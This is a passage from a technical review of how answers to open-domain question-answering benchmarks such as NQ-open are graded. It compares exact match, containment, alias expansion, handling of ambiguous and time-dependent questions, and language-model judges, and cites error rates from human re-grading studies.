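| ROUGE-L | 2/7 = 0.286 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Edit similarity with a threshold of 0.9 | 0.158, rejected | 0.250, rejected |

None of the yes-or-no rules grades both responses correctly, and the ROUGE-L threshold gets both wrong. Their scores differ only because the right response has six words and the wrong one has five. Any response of *n* words that includes a one-word accepted answer scores 2/(*n* + 1), so it passes with five words and fails with six. If the accepted answer has two words and the response includes both in order, the response can have up to 11 words and still pass.

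Overlap scores can also be high for a wrong name. Against the accepted answer "George W. Bush", the response "George H. W. Bush" scores 6/7, or 0.857, on both token F1 and ROUGE-L, although it names the father instead of the son. Exact match and containment both mark it incorrect.

### What a longer list changes

Because the program keeps the best result, adding an accepted answer cannot lower a system's score. If we add Jicheng, Yanjing, Dadu, Peiping and Nanjing to the Beijing list, a system that answers "Yanjing" gets the credit it should, but a system that answers "Nanjing" because it has confused Beijing with the modern city of Nanjing also gets credit.

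Adding accepted answers to the list helps long responses more than short ones, particularly under containment. Suppose each accepted answer has a 1% chance of appearing by accident in a long, wrong response, and that these chances are independent. The program then accepts 1% of such responses with one accepted answer and nearly 10% with ten. Accidental matches are much rarer under exact match because the whole response has to equal an entry.

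Containment would also change the result for the South African municipalities, whose names NQ-open lists as alternative answers. A complete answer that uses the official names would pass, but so would a response that gives one real municipality and seven invented ones.

*ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 29,270 questions about property in eight Chinese cities, scores lists more sensibly by computing F1 over whole items instead of words. Applied to the South African question, with its seven listed names, this rule would give 2/8, or 0.25, to a response that names only Buffalo City's municipality. A response that names all eight would score 14/15, or 0.93, instead of 1 because Cape Town is missing from the list.

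### Prompts, stopping points and answer extraction

A string-matching score also depends on how the model was prompted and which part of its output the software compares with the list. Kamalloo and colleagues ran InstructGPT on 301 NQ-open questions, first with no examples in the prompt and then with 64 sample questions and answers. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its accuracy, as judged by human graders, by only 4. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from giving answers in the expected form.

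According to *Revisiting NLI* (2025), smaller models often struggle to keep to a restrictive answer format even when they have considerable knowledge. This matters for the detector studies that use NQ-open, since most of them test small models.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026) went further and began the model's response with the first token of the accepted answer. With a language model as judge, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model tested, on English questions whose accepted answers had at least two tokens. Exact match and token F1 scores also rose. The cue may well help a model recall a fact, as the researchers argue, but it also imposes the list's wording. For example, a response that has to begin with the first token of "Peking" is very unlikely to give "Jicheng" instead.

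Even formatting that carries no information can affect accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied one separator character in the prompts of multiple-choice tests. Accuracy ranged from about 35% to 75% in one set of results, but varied by only about five points in another.

Grading software also needs a rule for where a response ends. When Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* added DROP, a benchmark that asks for numbers and other short answers, most models scored below 10 out of 100. The software cut off each response at the first full stop, so "12.25" became "12" and no model got a decimal answer right. Better models often answered correctly but then wrote another question, imitating the examples in the prompt, and the extra words before the full stop lowered their F1.

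The clean-up also caused mismatches, because it rewrote the accepted answer "10" as "10.0" but left a model's "10" unchanged if a line break followed it. Hugging Face estimated that a proper fix would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and removed DROP from the leaderboard. Ending an answer at the first full stop would cause similar errors on NQ-open, where it would cut "B. R. Ambedkar" to "B".

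If a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has to be removed before the response is matched. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), a program for running many benchmarks, has an option to do this. Without it, exact match would reject nearly every response, and containment would search the reasoning as well as the answer. A response that considered "Peking" in its reasoning but rejected it and answered "Nanjing" would then be marked correct if "Peking" were on the list.

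Some graders extract a final answer from a longer response. The program of Llabrés and colleagues takes the text after the words "FINAL ANSWER:" and counts the response as wrong if it finds no valid answer there. Their prompt also requires dates as YYYY-MM-DD, no commas in thousands, and a single space between a number and its unit. They argue that a system in real use must follow instructions as well as be right. That is reasonable for a competition, but a hallucination label based on such a grade would also apply to responses that gave the right answer without the tag.

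*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses a more flexible method to extract answers from an existing collection of worked solutions. The method looks for a boxed answer, then for "Final Answer:", then for "Answer:", and takes the last short statement if it finds none of these.

Better extraction can change results considerably. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes regrading mathematics answers with new software for extracting and comparing them. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, and by nearly 90 points for some models on some subsets.

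The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small language models, similarly complains that the parsers in public evaluation programs may miss right answers because of how the answers are formatted. The report uses internal software instead, which may well be more accurate but makes its scores hard to compare with those that other developers get from the public programs.

### Why some new benchmarks keep string rules

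String matching can go wrong in many ways, but several benchmarks from 2026 still choose not to leave all grading to a language model, partly because string rules are cheap. Llabrés and colleagues, whose group has evaluated more than 20,000 methods since 2020, point out that paying for a language model judge would exclude researchers with little money.

A string rule also gives the same response the same grade every time. *Causal Memory Policy* had a judge grade the same 50 responses 20 times, at the setting meant to minimize randomness, and the measured accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.38. The differences under study were about as large as that range, so the paper reports only the results of fixed rules. A fixed rule can still repeat the same mistake on every run, but anyone can read the script and find the line that turned "s-block" into "sblock". The corrected script can then regrade saved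 responses with almost no computation.

These advantages matter most when the question leaves little doubt about the form of the answer. Each question from Llabrés and colleagues has one correct answer, with a few variants such as "green" and "lime green". Some questions cannot be answered from the document. Their accepted answer is "Unknown", so a system can earn credit for abstaining, as it could in the original NQ.

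Zhang and colleagues obtain their answers from database queries and map services, and conclude that exact match is the most reliable measure for such answers. When they graded four models with both exact match and a judge, the accuracies differed by at most 0.0031, or about nine questions in a test set of roughly 2,900. The two methods disagreed on more questions than these totals show, because the judge made errors in both directions. It rejected correct lists whose items were in reverse order, and on "how many" questions it accepted responses that listed the items without giving a number.

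*TimeWarp* (2026), which tests AI agents on websites, uses fixed checks for all but two of its goals. Those two are subjective, so a judge grades them. The paper notes that careless checks can be brittle, so it adds answer clean-up. The results of its checks agreed with a judge's in 99.87% of cases.

Getting string matching to agree with human judgement takes careful work on each question. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* kept only questions with short answers and removed those with several plausible answers. In a check of 150 of the remaining questions, 94% had an unambiguous accepted answer, and string matching agreed with human judgement on 91.3%.

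## Where matching rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones

Three groups of researchers have graded responses to NQ-style questions by hand and compared the results with string matching.

### Three re-gradings by hand

The first came from EfficientQA, a 2020 competition for question-answering systems that take up little disk space. The organizers built a new test set in the same way as NQ-open, and Min and colleagues had three human raters judge each response from eight leading systems. Each rater worked out what the question meant, decided whether it was ambiguous, and graded the response as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. "Possibly correct" covered responses that were right on some reading of the question, or at some time since the web began. Two of the three raters had to agree on a grade.

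Microsoft's UnitedQA had the highest exact-match score, 54.0%. Raters judged 65.8% of its responses definitely correct and 78.1% at least possibly correct. The lower figure is safer, because the researchers looked at 50 questions with responses that had failed exact match but that raters had called possibly correct, and put up to 18% of them in categories "closer to invalid". One response dated the formation of a kind of iron-rich rock to "some 185 billion years ago", more than ten times the age of the universe.

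Kamalloo and colleagues compared exact match with human grading on 12 systems' responses to 301 questions from NQ-open. Two of the researchers graded each distinct response without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was on the list of accepted answers, and a third person settled their disagreements. Ten of the systems retrieve Wikipedia passages and give a short answer. One of these is FiD, whose score rose from 47.8% under exact match to 64.8% under human grading. The other two systems were InstructGPT with and without sample answers in the prompt. Without sample answers, InstructGPT tended to reply in long statements, and its score rose from 12.6% to 71.4%.

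The researchers calculated the human scores by expanding the list to include every response the graders had accepted, so a system that matched a wrong entry, such as "K'iche", presumably kept its credit. This re-grading is therefore good evidence about wrong rejections but not about wrong acceptances.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error. They graded five systems' responses to 3,020 NQ-open questions, after dropping 590 whose answers change over time or whose accepted answers were seriously flawed. They compared these grades with exact match for FiD and with containment for four language models, which usually answer in sentences. The table gives each outcome as a share of all responses.

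| | Right, according to people | Wrong, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by string matching | 57.5% | 1.1% |
| Rejected by string matching | 14.7% | 26.8% |

String matching rejected about 20% of the right responses and accepted about 4% of the wrong ones. Of the responses it rejected, 35% were right. That share grows as models improve. If string matching had the same error rates on a model that was right 90% of the time, about two thirds of the responses it rejected would be right.

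### Equivalent wording

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 responses that exact match had wrongly rejected by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" | Aliases, patterns, containment |
| List-style question | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the list | Score each item; add answers that people have checked |
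| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | A rule for how much detail is enough |
| Ambiguous question or wrong accepted answer | 14% together | Two dates for the next episode of *iZombie* | Several readings, a date of asking, a corrected list |

To spot equivalent wording, a grader can put each string into the same full sentence. If one sentence couldn't be true while the other is false, the strings differ only in wording. Most commonly, one string had a few more words than the other (11.4% of all 493). In another 10.1%, the response gave the accepted answer inside an explanation, as in "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", which containment would accept. Different names for the same person or thing made up 9.3%.

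Alias lists let a grader accept different names for the same thing. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each accepted answer in Freebase, a public database of people, places and other things, and added all its aliases. For example, the only accepted answer for the chief executive of Apple was "Timothy Donald Cook", so a system that said "Tim Cook" was marked wrong. The average NQ list grew from 1.74 entries to 13.04, and their system's exact-match score rose from 34.9% to 36.4%. The researchers checked 50 responses whose grade had changed to correct and agreed with 48 of the changes. They could not agree on whether "Rufus" was a good enough answer to who sang "Tell Me Something Good". The list had "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and Khan was a member of the band Rufus.

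The added names were nearly all valid, but they recovered only 1.5 points. Aliases don't help when a response writes a date in another format or paraphrases the accepted answer, because a database of names rarely has entries for numbers and ordinary phrases. The gain was 4.8 points on TriviaQA, where most answers are names.

Aliases can also be wrong for a particular question. Si and colleagues found that "Paris" had the alias "France", which is wrong when the question asks for a city in France. Another question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the accepted answer, "the people's club", had the alias "Everton F. C.", which is the club's name. Both questions came from SQuAD, where 16 of 50 training examples that the researchers had gained through aliases were wrong, compared with one of 50 for NQ. SQuAD's question writers worked from a paragraph that often opened with someone's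 alternative names, so more of their questions ask for one particular name.

A language model can add the formats that a database lacks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Return of EM*, first sorted the accepted answers by type, such as date, quantity or person. They then showed InstructGPT eight examples of suitable variants for each type and asked it to expand the list. For instance, it should produce "2 hours and 18 minutes" from "138 minutes". They tested the expanded lists on the responses Wang and colleagues had graded.

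| Accepted answers used for containment | Average agreement with human grades on NQ |
|---|---|
| Original list | 84.1% |
| With Freebase aliases | 85.0% |
| Expanded by InstructGPT from instructions alone | 82.0% |
| Expanded by InstructGPT with examples for each type of answer | 87.9% |

Without examples, expanding the list made grading worse, probably because the model added variants that were too loose. The careful version cost $1.93 for all of NQ. Anyone can reuse the expanded list and see which entry a response matched.

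When a list is expanded with aliases also matters, because names change. *CFMatch* (2024) has an optional step that looks up current aliases in Wikipedia, so that "Khalifa Tower" and "Burj Dubai" also count as correct when the list has only "Burj Khalifa".

Numbers need a range, like those in SimpleQA Verified. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted "3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as the same answer.

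### Lists and open-ended questions

A plural noun or a phrase such as "list of", "names of" or "an example of" often makes a list-style question easy to recognize. One question in the sample, "list of strict nature reserve in the Philippines", had six accepted places, far from a complete list. Another question was about when the Canadian Pacific Railway was "started and finished". The accepted answer was "between 1881 and 1885", and exact match rejected "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885". This question has a single complete answer with two parts, so a grader should check each date separately.

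When a list is missing answers, people can judge the answers that systems propose. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) found that some apparent errors were correct answers missing from the list, while some accepted answers had no good evidence behind them. For each question, it pooled the accepted answers with those of every system it was testing and judged them all against the evidence. This adds right answers to the list and removes wrong ones. But a missing correct answer that none of those systems gave stays off the list, so the next system tested may still lose credit for it. For a truly open question, such as the one about a government monopoly, no list is likely to be long enough.

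Human graders also differ on incomplete responses. Kamalloo and colleagues gave credit to a response that named any one of the listed items. Wang and colleagues told their graders to reject a response with one name if the question asked for four. Such rules can account for part of any difference between two human scores.

### Too much or too little detail

"Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" both answer the question "where is the citrus bowl held this year?" They differ in detail but do not conflict, since the stadium is in Orlando. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as ambiguous if it has two valid answers that cannot both be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and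 Europe are all true at once. The researchers used this definition to relabel as unambiguous 206 NQ questions that earlier work had called ambiguous. One asked where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its accepted answers named a peak, a state and a country.

A grader can use the test to check whether a response is true, but not whether it is useful. "Europe" is a poor answer for a tourist in Rome who asks where they are, so someone has to set a minimum level of detail. Wang and colleagues' guidelines accept "1840s" for when people first used the term "social justice", and "Canada" for where *Oak Island* was filmed, but if a question calls for an exact date, the day, month and year must all be right.

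Containment treats dates inconsistently. The rule accepts "July 4, 1960" when the list has "1960", but rejects "1960" when the list has "July 4, 1960". If the list has only the year, it would also accept a wrong day, such as "July 5, 1960". A safer fix is to list both the year and the full date, and to check every part of the date that the response gives.

### Ambiguous questions

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest study of ambiguity in NQ-open. Its annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question for each answer with as few changes as possible. For example, the first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November, so either date could be when it "came out". In the development and test sets, two people worked on each question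 and a third checked and combined their answers.

More than half of the questions in those two sets had several answers. A closer look at 100 items found these kinds of ambiguity, and some questions had more than one.

| What is unclear | Share | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 39% | In which season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | 5 (informally); 7 (legally) |
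| A property | 27% | How many episodes has season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25; 26 with a bonus episode |
| The person or thing | 23% | How many career sacks has the American football player Clay Matthews? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.); 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| The kind of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group); Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| The time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | 1 October 2017 (season 16); 25 September 2016 (season 15) |
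| Which of several questions | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill; Victor Hope |

Many ambiguities are hard to spot from the question alone. Someone who knows of only one Clay Matthews won't notice that a question about him is ambiguous. The EfficientQA raters agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.23). They also disagreed about which readings to allow. For the question of who has the most Super Bowl rings, the three raters gave three different grades to "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is the right answer if the question is about teams. Two raters called "Tom Brady" definitely correct and none called it incorrect, although two coaches have more rings.

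More than half of the questions are ambiguous, but ambiguity and wrong answers in the accepted lists together caused just 14% of the wrong rejections that Kamalloo and colleagues studied. This is probably because ambiguity affects a grade only when the system and the annotators choose different readings.

The simplest fix is to accept a correct answer to any plausible reading of the question. A system then gets full credit for reporting the son's sacks to someone who wanted the father's, but a grader who has only the question cannot call either answer wrong. The last row of the table needs different treatment because the person who asked wanted both names.

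AmbigQA goes further and requires a system to find all the answers. It computes F1 over whole answers, as ReCoQA does for lists. A system that gives only 16 November for the Harry Potter film has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. A stricter version of the score also requires the system to rewrite the question for each answer, and gives credit based on how well the system's changes match the annotators'.

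Later work defines a good response differently. The dataset ASQA extends AmbigQA by asking for one long answer covering all the readings. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question the system could ask. "Do you mean the father or the son?" may well be the most helpful reply to a question about Clay Matthews, but string matching would mark it wrong.

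Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, with an answer to each. The training reward is higher when the model covers all the known answers to an ambiguous request, and lower when it gives extra answers to an unambiguous one. They report precision, recall and full coverage on the test data, where full coverage is the share of requests for which the model finds every known answer. They used conversations and database queries, but the same measures would suit NQ-open.

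### Answers that change with time and place

"When does the next episode of iZombie air?" had at least two right answers in 2018, 26 February and 7 May, depending on the day someone asked. Zhang and Choi (2021) estimate in *SituatedQA* that the answers to about 16.5% of NQ-open questions depend on when or where someone asks them. This problem is separate from ordinary ambiguity, and people rarely notice it because they assume a question is about here and now.

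A question's answer can change over time even when the question has no obvious sign of this, such as "current", "next", "last" or "this year". The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. Zhang and Choi trained a small language model to identify time-dependent questions, and it classified 93.8% of test questions correctly. People scored about the same on a sample of 50.

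Zhang and Choi then had workers write a short timeline for each time-dependent question, with the current answer, the previous one and the dates they changed. In one test on 476 of these questions, 209 answers (44%) had changed between 2018 and February 2021. That is much higher than the 24% of time-sensitive NQ answers that Jiang and colleagues found out of date in 2025, even though Zhang and Choi's period ended four years earlier. One likely reason is that Zhang and Choi deliberately included more questions with answers in tables, such as sports records, which may change more often. The two studies also identified time-sensitive questions in different ways.

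An outdated list causes both kinds of error. Suppose it gives the 2018 holder of a record that someone has since broken. A system that names the new holder is marked wrong, and one that repeats the old name is marked right. The second system would look more reliable in a study of hallucination.

All the repairs fix a date or avoid the need for one:

- The AmbigQA annotators replaced the question with up to three dated versions, using the latest events before 1 January 2018. "The new family guy season" became "family guy season 16".
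- Zhang and Choi added a phrase such as "as of 2017" to the question.
- *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives the model an "effective year" along with the question.
- Wang and colleagues removed the time-dependent questions they found.

For a dataset as old as NQ-open, the simplest option is to remove questions whose answers change over time, but this leaves out the questions on which a model's knowledge is most likely to be out of date. Adding the date of asking to each question allows them to be kept, provided that both the system and the grader are given the date.

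Questions whose answers depend on place cause the same difficulty less often, because NQ's annotators tended to reject questions without a clear location. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria. When a retrieval system answered such questions with no place given, it matched the American answer in 23.8% of cases and the answer for less common places in 2.9%. A list of accepted answers written for American users would make this tendency hard to see.

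Adding a date or a place to a question still leaves the ordinary problems of wording. Zhang and Choi themselves answered 100 questions with a date and 100 with a place, and scored 57% and 34% respectively by exact match. They attributed the low scores to ambiguous questions and to equivalent forms such as "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945". More than half of the answers to the questions with a place involved dates or times.

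### Wrong acceptances

Wrong acceptances are rarer, and their rate depends heavily on how a system writes. Of the FiD responses that Wang and colleagues accepted by exact match, 0.4% were wrong. For the four systems they graded by containment, the share ranged from 0.3% for ChatGPT-4 to 4.0% for ChatGPT-3.5.

Wrongly accepted responses usually contain the accepted answer but deny it or mention it in passing. One question asks who wins the final fight in the film *Real Steel*, and the accepted answer is "Zeus". A model replied that the fight is between Atom and Zeus and that Atom wins. Containment accepts this response, and so did the human grader, which Lee and colleagues count as an annotation error. A person who skims a long response for the expected name can make the same mistake as the program, so the true rate of wrong acceptances may be somewhat higher than 1.1%.

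Matching also accepts a response that lists several guesses, such as "Peking, Nanjing or Xi'an", if one of them is the accepted answer. A grader can catch this by counting the answers the response gives. Precision penalizes it directly, since one right answer out of three scores 1/3. For negation, the best protection is to ask for a short final answer and match only that.

The remaining wrong acceptances come from errors in the list itself. One question asks whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first, and the list accepts "film", although the novel came out in 1976, some months before the film. Wang and colleagues, who give this example, discarded malformed entries but kept those that were only factually wrong, and graded against them. Their human graders would therefore also mark "film" as right, so their 1.1% leaves out this kind of error.

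One of the malformed entries, for the season in which Bart Bass dies in *Gossip Girl*, has an opening bracket as its only accepted answer. Clean-up reduces the bracket to an empty string. Exact match would then reject every real answer, but containment would be worse, because every response contains an empty string and would be marked correct.

Malformed entries are easy to find by searching for very short strings and for strings that become empty after clean-up. False entries are harder to find. If several unrelated systems give the same rejected answer, the list is worth checking, although the systems may all have learned the same mistake. For example, a system and a team of trivia experts both wrongly named Fort Hood as the largest US military base.

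### Whether matching still ranks systems correctly

If exact match lowered every score by the same amount, it would still show which system was best. Kendall's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if every pair of systems is in the same order in both rankings, 0 if as many pairs are in the same order as in opposite orders, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

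In EfficientQA, the raters put Facebook's Hybrid system ahead of UnitedQA, which had led by 0.11 points under exact match. Of the two systems in the class for software under 500 megabytes, NAVER's trailed by 1.4 points under exact match but led by 2.8 under the raters' grades. The other 26 of the 28 pairs of systems kept their order, which gives a correlation of 0.86 between the two rankings.

Kamalloo and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.23 between exact match and human grades. Most of the disagreement comes from the two versions of InstructGPT. Exact match ranked them last, while human graders put one first and the other level with the fourth-best system. Among the ten retrieval systems alone, the same scores give a correlation of about 0.66, but five of the ten are within about three points of each other, so their exact order means little.

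Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a suitable matching rule removes much of the problem. With exact match for FiD and containment for the language models, the order differed from the human one in only one of ten pairs: FiD came out ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, and people reversed them. (The paper prints two different sets of human scores. This comparison uses the set that fits its error rates.)

The EfficientQA organizers also compared the human ranking of systems on all questions with the human ranking on the unambiguous ones, about half of the set. They concluded that the order stayed the same. In their published scores, second and third place swap, by less than a point, but the other places don't change. Ambiguous questions therefore hardly change how people rank systems. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.23 in Kamalloo and colleagues, which concerns whether exact match ranks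 systems as people do.

An answer's style affects its grade less under pattern matching, but it still has an effect. On CuratedTREC, Kamalloo and colleagues had people grade 1,872 distinct responses from seven systems to questions from a 2002 competition. Pattern matching and human grading ranked the systems in the same order, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The winner of the 2002 competition, a heavily engineered program that scored 88.1%, beat all seven modern systems under pattern matching, but both versions of InstructGPT overtook it under human grading, by 1.9 and 2.9 points.

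## Using a language model to compare the response with the list

String rules compare spelling, so they reject many responses that mean the same as an accepted answer. A judge is a language model that reads the question, the accepted answers and the response, and decides whether the response is right. Judges accept many of the responses that string rules wrongly reject, but they also accept some false ones. Their grades also depend on their instructions, which vary widely between benchmarks.

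### What the judge sees and returns

Bulian and colleagues published an early judge, BEM, in 2022. They trained a small language model on pairs of answers that people had compared. BEM takes a question, one accepted answer and a response, and predicts whether the response is equivalent to the accepted answer. If a question has several accepted answers, the grading program runs BEM once for each and passes the response if BEM predicts that it is equivalent to any of them.

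The training pairs came from SQuAD, where each question has a passage to go with it. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that a judge of open-domain answers has no passage and may need knowledge of its own, for example to connect "Jicheng" with "Peking". They therefore also tried two large language models, InstructGPT and GPT-4, as judges. Their prompt gives the question, the accepted answer and the response, and ends with "Is candidate correct?" ("Jicheng" defeated the automatic graders all the same.)

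Wang and colleagues put all the accepted answers into one prompt, separated by slashes, and ask the model for "Yes" or "No". This needs only one call per response, but the order of a long list can matter. The InstructGPT judge of Kamalloo and colleagues rejected two responses that matched entries in the middle of a list. Moving those entries to the top would fix the error.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) show their judge only one "best answer" for each NQ-open question, because they expect it to recognize equivalent answers. The Beijing question has only one accepted answer, so the judge still sees the full list. On the South African question, a judge that sees only Buffalo City's municipality would have to know from memory that Johannesburg's is also right. For PopQA, another set of factual questions, the researchers show the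 judge the whole list and accept a response that agrees with any entry.

In some benchmarks, a response should include every answer on the list. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Its judge gives full credit to a response that reports all the accepted answers and partial credit to one that reports only some.

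Judges also differ in what they return. The judge in *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of knowledge about Nigeria, gives a one-token verdict. Pan and colleagues ask for a structured record of which accepted answers the response covers and what contradicts them. The grade follows mechanically from this record. The record takes more computation to produce than a one-token verdict, but it lets a person find the step that went wrong.

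Free-text verdicts are harder to use. In a study by Kamalloo and colleagues, GPT-4 twice replied "No, the candidate is correct", and twice requested more context instead of giving a verdict. A program that reads only the first word would misread the contradictory replies. Tao and colleagues count any unusable output from their judge as "not attempted", so a fault in the judge is recorded as an abstention by the system being graded.

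The judge might also answer a question in the response instead of grading the response. Bing Chat often ended its responses with a question such as "Do you want to know more about...?", so Wang and colleagues deleted these endings.

### Calling the judge only when exact match fails

Running exact match first and sending only the failures to a judge requires fewer calls to the judge. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. The judge can then raise a score but never lower it. The table gives the paper's scores on NQ for four models before further training.

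| Model | Exact match | Exact match, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31.2 | 47.2 |
| Search-R1-7B | 48.0 | 55.6 |

Search-R1, a specialized search agent, leads Qwen3-8B by 19 points under exact match and by about 5 with the judge. Its training presumably taught it to give short answers in the expected form. Switching from exact match to the judge can also change which training method looks better. When Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B further, their own method scored 1.4 points below the standard one on NQ under exact match, but 2.8 points above it with the judge.

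Running exact match first prevents the judge from rejecting an answer that is on the list. GPT-4 made this error when grading "Jermaine Jackson" as the person who sings "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson. The song is by Rockwell, and Jermaine sang backing vocals, so GPT-4 may have treated Rockwell as the correct answer. But exact match also gives credit to responses that match false entries on the list. A response of "K'iche" to the question about Mexico's largest ethnic group would be accepted without reaching the judge.

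### The grading rules of SimpleQA Verified

Several recent studies reuse or adapt the prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA. The prompt gives the judge a "gold target", meaning the accepted answer, and the judge assigns one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues revised the prompt for SimpleQA Verified. To find the original grader's weak points, they had it mark each of a set of responses ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and then read the responses whose grades varied most. They identified four main kinds: right answers with extra information, numbers that were nearly right, claims that the information does not exist, and evasive replies.

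Most of the prompt's examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children, with "Malia and Sasha" as the accepted answer.

| Response, in brief | Grade |
|---|---|
| "sasha and malia obama" | Correct |
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| "Malia." | Incorrect |
| "Malia, Sasha, and Susan." | Incorrect |
| I don't know their names, but he has three children | Incorrect |
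| He has two children; one is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| Three possible pairs of names, one of them right, with no choice between them | Not attempted |

A response is incorrect if it contradicts the accepted answer, and not attempted if it neither gives that answer nor contradicts it. "Malia" alone is incorrect, presumably because it implies that there is only one child. If the response also admits that a second name is missing, it is graded as not attempted.

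The last row shows one of the revisions. The original prompt, which Tao and colleagues reprint, gives nearly the same response as an example of an incorrect answer. Haas and colleagues now allow a response to mention several candidates if it gives one as its final answer, which the judge then grades. A response that lists guesses without a final answer counts as not attempted, so it earns no credit but isn't marked incorrect either, even if every guess is wrong. On the Beijing question, "Shanghai or Xi'an, I'm not sure" would get the same grade as "I don't know".

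Other graders are stricter. *EtCon* (2025), a study of how to edit the facts stored in a model, has its judge mark a final answer such as "Paris or London" incorrect. The *NaijaFacts* judge uses only two grades and marks even a refusal incorrect. A model that often hedges would therefore appear to make many more errors on *NaijaFacts* than on SimpleQA Verified.

For numbers, the original prompt required a response to be right to the last significant figure of the accepted answer, but one of its examples broke this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m. In SimpleQA Verified, the judge checks the response against the listed range instead. If the range is 118,000 to 122,000, "119k" is correct and "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the accepted answer. That seems too generous, because a system could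 turn many of its wrong numbers into abstentions by adding "around".

The prompt allows some missing detail. If the question asks for a city, "San Francisco" is enough when the accepted answer is "San Francisco, California". It also accepts misspelled names if they clearly refer to the same person. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge benchmark covering many fields, is stricter where the question sets a format. One of its questions asks for a software version in the form x.y.z, and the judge must reject "1.5" because the accepted answer is "1.5.0".

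### Three ways to treat an added claim

Models often add other information to their answers. Haas and colleagues instruct the judge to grade only the part of a response that directly answers the question, unless the rest contradicts the accepted answer. The original SimpleQA prompt is stricter about hedging, which it permits only if the response contains "no incorrect information or contradictions". *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a study of judges, keeps that condition in its prompt.

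*InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest rule. The judge passes a response only if it has exactly the same meaning as one accepted answer, with "nothing meaningful" missing or added. In doubtful cases, the judge must fail the response.

Suppose a system answers the Beijing question with "I think it was Peking, the spelling that The New York Times used until 1996". The core answer is right, but the newspaper changed its spelling in 1986. The table also gives the grades for the same response with the year corrected.

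| Prompt | Added year is wrong (1996) | Added year is right (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct | Correct |
| Original SimpleQA prompt, read literally | Incorrect, if the judge notices the error | Correct |
| *InfoMem* | Incorrect | Incorrect |

A study would record no error in either response with the first prompt and an error in both with the third. Only the second prompt separates the true addition from the false one, and it requires information that isn't in the list. The judge can't infer from "Peking" when a newspaper changed its style guide. It has to recall the date from its training, so it will catch false additions about famous subjects more often than about obscure ones.

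*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, says it penalizes only direct contradictions because its judge does not see the filings and cannot tell whether an addition has any support. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which studies whether models fail to store facts or to recall them, goes further and explicitly allows correct answers to contain small inaccuracies or "hallucinated details", within limits.

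*AuthTrace* (2026), which tests systems on collections of a single author's writing, allows partial credit. Its judge gives a score from 0 to 3 that takes account of how much of the accepted answer the response covers and how much incorrect, irrelevant or redundant material it contains. The false date would probably lower the score, by an amount that depends on how serious the judge thought the error was.

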